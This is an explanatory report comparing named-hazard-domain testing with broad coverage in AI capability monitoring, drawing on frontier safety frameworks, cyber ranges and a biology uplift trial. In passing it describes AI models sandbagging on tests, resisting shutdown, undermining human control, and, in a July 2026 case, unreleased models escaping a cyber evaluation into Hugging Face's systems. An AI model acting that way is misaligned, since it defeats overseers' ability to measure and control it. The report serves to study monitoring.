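# Named hazard domains or broad coverage: choosing what AI monitoring measures

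## What monitors choose between

AI monitoring is the repeated testing of AI models to find out what they can do and how they behave, early enough for someone to act on the result. The companies that build the most capable models do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and research centres such as Shanghai AI Laboratory. None of them can test everything, because a general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions, draft contracts and plan journeys, and nobody has a complete list of what else it can do.

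Each monitor therefore has to choose whether to test thoroughly in a few fields, test widely, or divide its budget between the two. The few fields would be ones, such as biological weapons, where somebody has worked out how a model could contribute to severe harm. Wide testing is done in the hope of catching dangers that nobody has described.

The choice matters more because thorough testing takes a lot of work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out which dangerous abilities the company tracks and what it will do about them, starts with automated tests. It then adds what OpenAI calls deep dives, which include laboratory studies with real biological materials, attacks on the model by human experts, and assessments by outside evaluators. Testers may also need a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since a refusal hides what the model could have done. *Frontier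 AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round of tests at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which covered thirteen models but updated only five of the seven risk areas on the laboratory's list.

### The terms, with a toddler

A household with a two-year-old offers an everyday version of each term that the debate needs.

In this report, *monitoring* means regularly testing what a model can do, unless the text specifies live supervision. AI companies use the same word for supervising a model live while it works. OpenAI's new live supervision system examines every token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes) and adds roughly 20% to the computing bill, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

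A *capability domain* is a field of skill that testers can treat as a unit. Examples are climbing for the child, and cybersecurity and laboratory biology for a model.

A *threat model* describes how a capability could lead to harm, including who or what causes the harm, the steps involved, and the result. For example, a toddler who can climb could push a chair to the stove, climb up, pull the handle of a pan, and be scalded by boiling water. Until someone works out these steps, climbing seems like normal toddler behavior.

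Climbing then becomes a *named hazard domain*, an area of capability that monitors track because a threat model links it to severe harm. The parents now test it on purpose, by checking whether she can move the chair yet.

*Broad coverage* means choosing tests that represent a wide range of capabilities and behaviour, without requiring a threat model for each one. Similarly, a nurse at a regular check-up examines a child's balance, grip, speech and memory without having a particular accident in mind for any of them.

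An *untargeted reserve* is the part of a monitoring budget that may not be used on named hazard domains. Suppose the parents set aside half an hour every Sunday to watch the child play, and don't let themselves use it to check the stove again. The half hour is a reserve only because of that rule, since checking the stove would otherwise always seem more urgent.

OpenAI's work on biological weapons shows how much is involved in taking a named hazard domain seriously. In its threat model, an AI model helps a "novice", someone with basic technical training in a relevant subject, create a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have allowed. Terror attacks by small groups then become more likely and more frequent. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and has experts write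 tests that cover them, including questions about how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. A score above a preset threshold is a sign that the model may have reached the level OpenAI calls High. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs this and the other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. At the next level, Critical, a model needs them during development too, and OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified what they are.

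The toddler's regular check-up has no such prepared responses. If the nurse notices that the child has an unusually strong grip, it isn't obvious what anybody should do. This difference between results with and without a prepared response will come up often.

### Why uneven progress makes the choice matter

The choice between named hazard domains and broad coverage matters because a model can be weak in most fields and suddenly strong in one, and monitors would catch that only if someone was testing that field. If models improved at the same rate in every field, the choice would matter little, since a monitor could measure any one field and infer the rest.

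Suppose a model's abilities fall into twenty fields, it answers 40% of test questions correctly in each, and a monitor can ask at most 400 questions per round. In the next version, one field jumps from 40% to 90% and the others stay the same. The average over all fields rises only from 40% to 42.5%, so a monitor that tracks only the overall score will probably miss the jump.

A monitor that divides the 400 questions among four fields has 100 for each. It will detect the jump if it occurs in one of those four fields, but miss it if it occurs in any of the other sixteen. A monitor that covers all twenty fields has 20 questions for each, which is enough to detect a fifty-point jump in any of them but not enough for smaller changes. For a rise from 40% to 60%, the standard error of the measured change (the typical size of the error that chance alone produces) is about 7 points with 100 questions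 and about 15 points with 20. The concentrated monitor's results would therefore be good evidence that the rise was real, while the rise measured by the broad monitor could be due to chance.

Testing many fields lightly can therefore reveal large surprises in any of them, while testing a few fields thoroughly can also reveal small surprises in those few. The example favors broad coverage by assuming that twenty questions in the right field would reveal a danger. The wet-lab studies suggest that they might not for biological weapons. The example also puts concentrated testing at a disadvantage by treating all twenty fields as equally likely to hide something terrible, which nobody believes.

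Real progress in a single domain can be abrupt. Liu and colleagues' report of February 2026 summarises results on older cyber exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice server and find a hidden string. Models quickly solved the easy and medium-difficulty tasks, but they consistently failed those that required long planning and rarely recovered when the first attempt went wrong. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described significant advances in cybersecurity that it had found "over the past few days" in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level. By 1 September, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports, it had concluded that Astra can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step,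 if it has the right tools and access.

The tests and the models differ, so the two findings aren't a direct before-and-after comparison. They also don't show that Astra's other skills stayed the same. But OpenAI went from the evaluations to the warning in days, and it could move that fast because cybersecurity was on its list and already had a written threshold. The two camps disagree about whether OpenAI would have noticed an equal jump in a field without a threshold.

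### Three reasons why a hazard goes unmeasured

Tests sometimes fail to predict a harm because the monitors did not imagine it. They can also fail for two other reasons, which call for different fixes.

An **unmodeled threat** is a harm for which nobody had written down a threat model when the tests were chosen. It is like a toddler unlocking a phone and ordering a garden shed when no parent had listed that as a risk. Collusion between AI agents to defraud people has no category of its own on OpenAI's list, but it is not an unmodeled threat, because it is on Shanghai's list and a description of it has been in print for some time. The only remedy for unmodeled threats is to look beyond the lists, and few companies promise to do that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies, and most scored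 near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks.

Some hazards are missing from a list because someone considered them and left them out. That decision may be wrong, but the hazard was foreseen. Persuasion is the clearest example among the AI lists. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from its framework for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said that the risks of persuasion don't fit the framework's criteria and that many of them need solutions at the level of society. Outside the framework, it kept its rules against political manipulation and its investigations of influence campaigns. If removing persuasion was a mistake, the remedy is to argue about that decision, and a budget for unimagined hazards would be an odd way to correct it.

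**The hazard was on the list, but the testing was bad.** The parents did test whether the child could climb, but they used a chair too heavy for the child to move. Tests of AI models can go wrong in many ways. Testers may put too little effort into drawing out the model's best performance (elicitation). The model may underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Or the automatic test may measure something that only resembles the dangerous skill. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

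Live supervision can fail for a similar reason. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Cybersecurity was on the list, but OpenAI had not switched on live supervision for the model that escaped. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A better estimate of the model's abilities in this known domain would have helped, but it is not obvious that thinking of more domains would have.

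It isn't always clear whether a harm counts as unmodeled. OpenAI keeps a second list of "Research Categories", for abilities that might cause or contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet its conditions for full tracking. One is autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running. OpenAI has identified this danger but considers the threat models for it too immature, and doesn't claim to have finished describing it. Such cases are best counted as considered and held back, with "unmodeled" kept for harms that had no written description at all. Otherwise every monitoring failure becomes an argument for broad coverage, even those that more careful work on the existing list would have prevented.

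### What five bodies watch

The table shows the domains on the lists of five prominent monitors. The entries for OpenAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory come from the documents already introduced. The others come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026, and later), version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda.

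| Body | Document | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Tracked: biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Under research: long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by the model in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
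| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; reasoning that could let a model undermine human control |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research agenda | Cyber misuse; dual-use chemistry and biology; criminal misuse; autonomous systems; human influence; resilience of society |
| Liu and colleagues (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | Risk analysis report, version 1.5 (February 2026) | Cyber offence; biological and chemical; persuasion and manipulation; strategic deception and scheming; uncontrolled AI research; self-replication; collusion |

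The rows describe different kinds of commitment. OpenAI's own policy requires it to have safeguards in place when a model crosses one of its thresholds. The UK Institute studies its areas and reports on them, but has no power to hold back a release. Shanghai uses its seven areas to organise a research report. A gap in a row doesn't prove that an organisation neglects that area. OpenAI, for example, still studies persuasion but doesn't list it.

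The lists are very similar. Every row includes chemistry and biology and, in some form, the possibility that a model does research or acts for long periods without people in charge. The five bodies may have identified the same dangers independently, or they may have read one another's documents. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing categories. If the lists borrow from each other, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are complete.

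Several entries, including sandbagging and strategic deception, are behaviours a model might be inclined towards rather than fields of skill. OpenAI defines sandbagging as an "ability and propensity". A list of named hazard domains can therefore cover conduct as well as skill. It differs from broad coverage in that it includes only items with a described path to harm.

### Has OpenAI rewritten its framework?

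OpenAI's row may become outdated. On 18 August 2026 the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, its response to the Hugging Face break-in and to the first results on Astra. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was "in the process of rewriting" the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds described in the framework. Infosecurity Magazine reported the plan more mildly, as a wish to "evolve" the framework.

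There is no sign that OpenAI had published the new version by late November 2026. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it linked to its announcement of the April 2025 edition. The nine posts from 7 October to 9 November on its news page, OpenAI's *Safety*, include a revised Model Spec (the company's rules for how its models should behave) but no new framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers how the company contains and supervises models, from training through use by its own staff to public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes it at length in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) without reporting a new set of domains. Version 2 is therefore the best guide to what OpenAI tracks.

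Press accounts of that version are not always reliable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists "harmful persuasion" among the high-risk areas, sixteen months after OpenAI removed it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who named research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, which are the three tracked categories in the official text.

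Part of the confusion may come from a second document. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026), but it does not list persuasion.

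### The three positions

Some argue that tests should focus on the few domains with a worked-out path to severe harm, because those are the only domains where monitors know what to measure and what to do about the result. Others argue that tests should represent the whole range of what models can do, because the next serious danger may come from a field that nobody has thought to list. A third group would cover the named hazard domains and reserve a fixed part of the budget for tests outside them.

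## The case for concentrating on named hazard domains

Supporters of concentrated testing accept that they will miss some surprises. They think this is worthwhile because people can use the results of a test designed around a particular danger to decide what to do, which they usually can't do with a high score on a general test.

### From threat model to test

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) sets out that route and illustrates it with one cybersecurity example. An official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure, such as a water plant.

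Testers have to define the decision their results will inform before they write any tasks. In the example, experts will read the results and advise the official, who cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction. Those limits save work, because testers don't need a scenario about attacks on nuclear plants if the jurisdiction has none.

The testers then turn the general worry into a scenario. Here the official chooses insiders, developers who work for the company that runs the infrastructure. That choice determines which skill matters most, which Gekker and colleagues call the critical capability. They look for skills that remove a bottleneck for the attacker, handle the hardest part of the attack, or let the attacker work on a much larger scale. An insider can already write software and knows the company's systems, so a model that helps with either adds little danger. But the insider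 can't get from one computer to the more important ones on the same network while keeping harmful code running. Security specialists call this lateral movement, and the testers test whether the model can help with it.

The testers also need a threshold, the level at which the skill becomes dangerous. In the example, the model crosses it if its code spreads through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts. The testers can run those attempts against the security products that infrastructure operators in the jurisdiction must use. Gekker and colleagues want experts to argue about the 10% while designing the test, because a dispute then is far less harmful than one after the results are in.

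Testers who skip these steps get scores that are hard to interpret. Several research groups have measured cyber skill with puzzles from CSAW, a public hacking competition, but one of those puzzles mostly tests finding a path through a maze. A model that got better at mazes could raise its cyber score without becoming more useful to the insider.

Gekker and colleagues, all at Pattern Labs, base this advice on practice. They have not tested experimentally whether tests designed this way predict harm better, and they say such an experiment would be valuable. A monitor that follows their advice must still choose what to cover within each domain. Even for a single skill, such as finding flaws in software, they recommend testing different kinds of flaw and different programming languages, because a model can improve suddenly at one and not at another.

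### Choosing what goes on the list

Few capabilities justify this much work, so a monitor needs a rule for picking them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes one. A tripwire capability is one whose appearance triggers safeguards that a developer agreed to in advance, even if the developer has to delay a release to put them in place. Karnofsky wants a good tripwire to meet five criteria:

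- A plausible threat model connects the capability to a risk for society at large, if developers release the model widely without special safeguards.
- The safeguards could be difficult to build. If a cheap fix exists, developers can simply apply it now.
- Without those safeguards, there is a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe that costs more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one that costs more than $10 billion.
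- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could run in practice.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The larger of the two damage figures requires a lower probability. If "nontrivial" meant 1% and "substantial" meant 10%, for instance, both would come to an expected loss of $1 billion. The figures rest on a cost-benefit principle that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of holding back useful applications. Karnofsky compares the figures with past disasters. Estimates for the COVID-19 pandemic run to trillions of dollars, far above both figures, while one estimate for the 2017 NotPetya malware attack is $10 billion, which only just reaches the lower one. He concedes that the case for his cyber tripwires is probably weaker than for some of the others.

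The damage criterion is strict because it counts only the harm that remains after society has reacted. Suppose a model is excellent at fraud. After the first incidents, banks would invest in better detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, and the potential for fraud could shrink before the losses became enormous. Fraud therefore isn't on Karnofsky's list, even though its threat model is easy to write. The list has six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyber operations, one for persuasion and one for the automation of AI research.

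OpenAI also uses five criteria to decide which capabilities it tracks, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents them as signs that the company should prepare for a capability in advance. The risk must be *plausible*, meaning that someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. It must be *measurable* with tests that closely track the potential for that harm, and *severe* by the standard OpenAI uses throughout its framework. It must be *net new*, meaning that the same kind of perpetrator could not have caused the same harm, at that scale and for that cost, with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible measure can stop it once it has begun.

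OpenAI's monetary threshold, hundreds of billions of dollars, is far higher than Karnofsky's, and the company doesn't consider whether a capability will emerge soon or whether safeguards would be hard to build. Persuasion is on Karnofsky's list but not on OpenAI's. The criteria greatly reduce the number of candidate domains, but people who apply similar criteria can still produce different lists.

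In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's criteria confine the whole framework to specific, named and measurable dangers. That description is fair, but supporters of concentration would say the restriction is intentional. The post's objection to the word "irremediable" is harder for them to answer. It grants that people's ability to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it off the list. But a sufficiently persuasive model might also persuade people not to stop it. Whether a harm is irremediable would then depend on the capability that the criterion is supposed to help classify.

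Karnofsky's proposal also calls for some caution. A short list suits AI companies because they have to pay for the tests. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He also calls his damage estimates rough and says that none of the threat models behind them had yet led to an in-depth public report.

### Severe harms may cluster in a few fields

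The argument for a short list depends on severe harm being concentrated in a few domains. OpenAI says it believes that only a limited set of abilities could make AI a new source of severe harm.

One $100 billion catastrophe does as much damage as ten thousand $10 million accidents. If a few fields account for nearly all the possible catastrophes, a monitor could ignore most of what a model can do and still cover most of the expected damage.

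Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives a reason to expect this kind of concentration. AI can supply some of the resources a person needs to cause harm, but it often leaves others missing. A model may explain how to enrich uranium without supplying any centrifuges, or write propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts it. A skill becomes dangerous when it removes an obstacle that was actually stopping someone, and most skills don't. Cyberattacks are unusual because the whole operation takes place online, and because AI training favours skills whose results are easy to check, like coding.

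This explains why many impressive skills are harmless, but it doesn't establish that the dangerous ones are few. The main evidence for that is agreement among experts. Karnofsky reports that all the major efforts he knew of had settled on the same four domains or similar ones. However, he developed his own threat models from conversations with company teams, the American and British safety institutes, and specialists who advise on dangerous-capability tests, and many of these people had contributed to the other lists. He also leaves to future work a systematic survey of all plausible threats, so the domains were chosen without one. Nobody can show that a list made this way is complete, so supporters of concentration have to rely on their judgement that it nearly is.

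### What depth costs

The argument for thorough testing is stronger. Karnofsky points out that easy tests are informative as long as models fail them. A model that can't answer questions about pathogens can't coach a novice through producing one. But as models improve and begin to pass, easy tests no longer distinguish a knowledgeable model from a dangerous one, just when monitors most need to tell them apart.

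For example, in one biology study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. That looks like a large uplift (how much better people do a harmful task with AI than without it), although writing a protocol isn't the same as carrying it out.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Their experiment was close to the limit eval that Karnofsky had sketched for biological weapons. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants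 worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the laboratory work itself. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a gap that small. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI slightly hindering people or more than doubling their success rate.

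The trial supports the case for depth because it shows how much results on a written test can differ from performance in practice, although the two studies used different people, tasks and statistics, so the 4.7 and the 1.4 aren't directly comparable. The trial also shows that an in-depth study can still be inconclusive. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the results came out in February 2026, the models were at least six months old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

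Participants attended 37 sessions on average, which comes to roughly 22,600 hours in total, or more than twelve years of work for one full-time employee. A monitor who spread those hours evenly over twenty domains would have about 1,100 for each, far too few to repeat this trial. Supporters of concentration can fairly argue that if 22,600 hours in one domain didn't settle the question, a twentieth of that would have had no chance of settling it.

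Cybersecurity tests need fewer people, but they take a lot of computing and preparation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a practice network that models can attack safely) that simulates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI thinks the attack would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

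Ten attempts is a small number, so the newer version of Mythos Preview may have done better by luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would do at least this well about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of progress because no model had finished it before.

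Each attempt at a range could use up to 100 million tokens, so ten attempts can take a billion. AISI's shorter cyber tasks have a limit of 2.5 million tokens each, and they were becoming too easy to measure the best models. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. The ranges still separated the models, partly because they show how far each failed attempt got. For example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores progress through them. A simple pass-or-fail score would have made Mythos Preview's April failure on Cooling Tower, a range about attacks on industrial equipment, falsely reassuring. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily show any weakness at attacking industrial systems.

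But the range would not show Gekker and colleagues' official what a model could do against the security products in real use, because nobody defends the simulated network and a model faces no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it is working on ranges with active defences. So even in one of the best-tested domains, there is still a gap between the test and the threat model. Supporters of concentration see this as a reason to close such gaps in a few domains before starting on new ones.

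### A result needs a response

Supporters of concentrated testing think most findings from broad testing would be like a nurse noticing a toddler's unusually strong grip and not knowing what to do about it. The findings would be interesting and perhaps a little worrying, but nobody would be responsible for acting on them.

Naming a hazard domain in advance lets developers prepare a response before monitors detect the danger, which matters because some safeguards take a long time to develop. Karnofsky's examples are protecting a model from theft by a determined state, making it refuse dangerous requests reliably, and detecting whether it is pursuing power against its developers' wishes. He considers the last two unsolved problems. If monitors discover a danger before anyone has worked on its safeguards, the discovery may come too late to help.

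OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best recent example of a prepared response. Constantin reports that the company's new live supervision has covered all use of Astra with tools since 7 August, the day OpenAI warned that the model might be Critical. The supervision aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

But the preparation was incomplete. OpenAI had a threshold and a rule for what to do when a model crossed it, but it was still working out the details when Astra did. In April 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September 2026, it rated Astra Critical under the old version.

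The argument also has a gap. It gives monitors good reason to prepare responses to the dangers they know about, but it doesn't show that unexpected findings are useless. If safeguards take years to develop, somebody has to notice the danger years ahead, and people can't start preparing for a danger that no test has revealed.

### A fixed list is easier to enforce

A company that gets a worrying result just before a launch has a strong incentive to explain it away. If it published its threshold a year earlier, outsiders can compare what it did with what it promised. They can check much less if it only promised to "look for anything concerning". This is why Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that experts can apply without a new argument.

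Astra again provides some support. In August, according to Constantin, OpenAI paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. Both decisions were expensive, but they followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so it's hard to say how much the written threshold contributed.

The larger difficulty is that OpenAI has been enforcing its own rules, which can leave its duties vague even when the thresholds are clear. Its leadership can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group. Under certain conditions, including a public acknowledgement, the company can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the company for not saying how confident it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

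OpenAI has since proposed that companies adopt shared limits on how capable their systems may become, and that they demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have. A fixed list makes outside enforcement possible, but someone with the power to stop a release still has to enforce it.

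### Can one tripwire stand in for several?

A short list leaves out many dangers that monitors already know about. Karnofsky answers that some of them don't need their own tests, because another tripwire would give a warning first.

His main example is AI that could run research projects by itself. Such AI might be dangerous in robotics, surveillance and other fields, but he sets a tripwire only for research on AI. He expects models to master that first because developers are especially likely to train for it, experiments give results quickly, and little of the work requires a physical presence. If he's right, monitors can test models thoroughly on AI research and treat a high score as a warning about the other fields.

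If he's wrong, the list has to grow and testing becomes much less concentrated. His claim is the weakest premise in the case, so it matters when such a proxy would fail.

One problem is that the warning could come too late. Suppose a monitor tests every three months, and the safeguards against dangerous surveillance research take six months to build. If a model passed the AI research threshold the day after a test, the monitor wouldn't find out for three months. The safeguards would then be ready in time only if the model passed that threshold at least nine months before the dangerous surveillance ability arrived. Karnofsky's reasons are about the order in which the abilities arrive, and they can't be used to estimate the time between them.

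A proxy can also fail because the danger comes from a different kind of model. CSIS describes an experiment from August 2026 in which researchers used models trained on genomes to design thousands of candidate viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed expert researchers and a lot of laboratory screening, so it doesn't show that novices could do the same. But genome models could become very good at designing viruses without being any good at AI research, so a tripwire for AI research might never be triggered. Karnofsky recognises that specialised biological tools might need their own tripwires.

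Related skills can improve at different speeds. AISI compares its cyber results with those of METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of software tasks that models can complete. In February 2026 the two trends looked similar. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and METR's results implied 4.2 months for software. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's cyber trend predicted, but adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortened the software doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. A monitor using software as a proxy for cyber might have missed the jump. This evidence is only suggestive, because a trend fitted to many models won't move much when one more is added, and AISI doesn't yet know whether the cyber jump is the start of a faster trend.

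Broader proxies can miss more. In its proposal for shared limits, OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other tests. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure doesn't pick up improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable while its perplexity stayed the same.

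Even when a proxy gives good warning, people may not know how to respond. Karnofsky says that once AI can automate AI research, many different risks could develop quickly, and that it might be important to prepare for a wide variety of them beforehand. That is sensible, but it gives up part of the expected advantage of named domains, because an alarm that could mean robotics, surveillance or something else doesn't come with a specific response.

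OpenAI has moved away from this kind of grouping. In 2025 it split its Model Autonomy category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation, partly because self-improvement requires different tests from the other two. Monitors who rely on a proxy can check it by occasionally running a thorough test in one of the fields it should cover. If a model does dangerously well there while still below the AI research threshold, the proxy has failed and that field needs its own tripwire.

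## The case for broad coverage

A prepared response helps only if it was prepared for the right danger, and supporters of broad coverage doubt that anyone can pick the right dangers in advance. They would therefore give up some depth in the known domains for a chance of noticing dangers elsewhere. They have several reasons, but not all of them support testing more fields.

### Nobody can show that a list is complete

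If a developer tests a model in its named hazard domains, finds nothing alarming and concludes that the model is safe to release, the developer is assuming that its list includes every serious path to harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, call this the assumption of comprehensive threat modeling. The developer is also assuming that its tests resemble the real task closely enough and that its testers drew out the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to make developers state and defend these assumptions. A developer that can't do so would have to halt development, just as it would if a test revealed an unacceptable danger.

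Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify the completeness assumption for misuse by people. In their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they explain that testers must be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers needn't discover everything the model could do, because an attacker can exploit only abilities that a human can bring out. Testers also have some advantages, since they can work with a version of the model that has had no safety training, or train it further on a dangerous task. They lose these advantages if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or if someone steals them. A hostile state may also have better specialists than the testers. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current tests miss important threats, so they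 consider the assumption defensible for misuse only in principle.

Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption is much harder to defend for a model that acts on its own. Testers then have to anticipate what the model might do, including ways of causing harm that no human has considered. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genomes, which might notice biological dangers that specialists had missed. A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Testers can sometimes counter this by training the model on examples of the task, but they can't do so for an attack nobody has invented, because no examples exist.

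One objection is that nobody can show broad coverage to be complete either. Barnett and Thiergart regard these limits as fundamental to any method that judges a model by its observed behaviour, and they advise against relying on tests as the main way of ensuring safety. They don't propose wider testing as the remedy. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, also describes AI threat modelling as at an early stage. But it says governments should ideally work from accurate threat models and matching benchmarks, which amounts to a better list. So someone could accept that every list is incomplete and still prefer to spend the money on improving the list or on restraining development.

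Supporters of broad coverage need only argue that some serious dangers lie outside the lists of named hazards, and that a little effort there would reveal more than the same effort in a domain testers have studied for years. The second claim depends on how much open-ended testing finds, and showing that the lists are incomplete doesn't establish that.

### Sudden jumps under a smooth average

A short list is less safe if monitors can't foresee new abilities in time to add them. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, gave an influential reason to think they may not be able to. They observed that developers can predict a model's general performance very well, because it gets better at predicting text along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as its size, training data and computing power increase together. Yet its ability at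 a particular task can stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rise sharply.

They compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. The table shows their three examples, with size measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Task | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition (GPT-3) | Under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters; 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
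| MMLU, a test of language understanding (Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing would give 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing programs (Google models) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

These jumps are less sudden than they look. The largest GPT-3 model is about thirteen times the size of the one that scored 8%, and the Gopher comparison spans a nearly fiftyfold difference in size. Models of intermediate size might have shown more gradual improvement. Only the programming example compares models that differ by a factor of two, and it has the smallest rise.

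Scoring can also make steady progress look abrupt. Suppose an answer has three digits and counts only if all three are right. A model that gets each digit right 20% of the time, independently of the others, scores 0.8%. At 43% per digit it scores 8%, and at 93% it scores 80%. A monitor who gave marks for each correct digit would have seen the improvement much earlier. This is why AISI's count of completed steps was useful even when a simulated attack failed.

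However, partial marks give a warning only in fields that somebody is testing. The sudden change can also matter in itself, because some harms require every step in a chain to succeed. An attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps may achieve nothing, so a slightly better model that completes the last step can increase the danger sharply.

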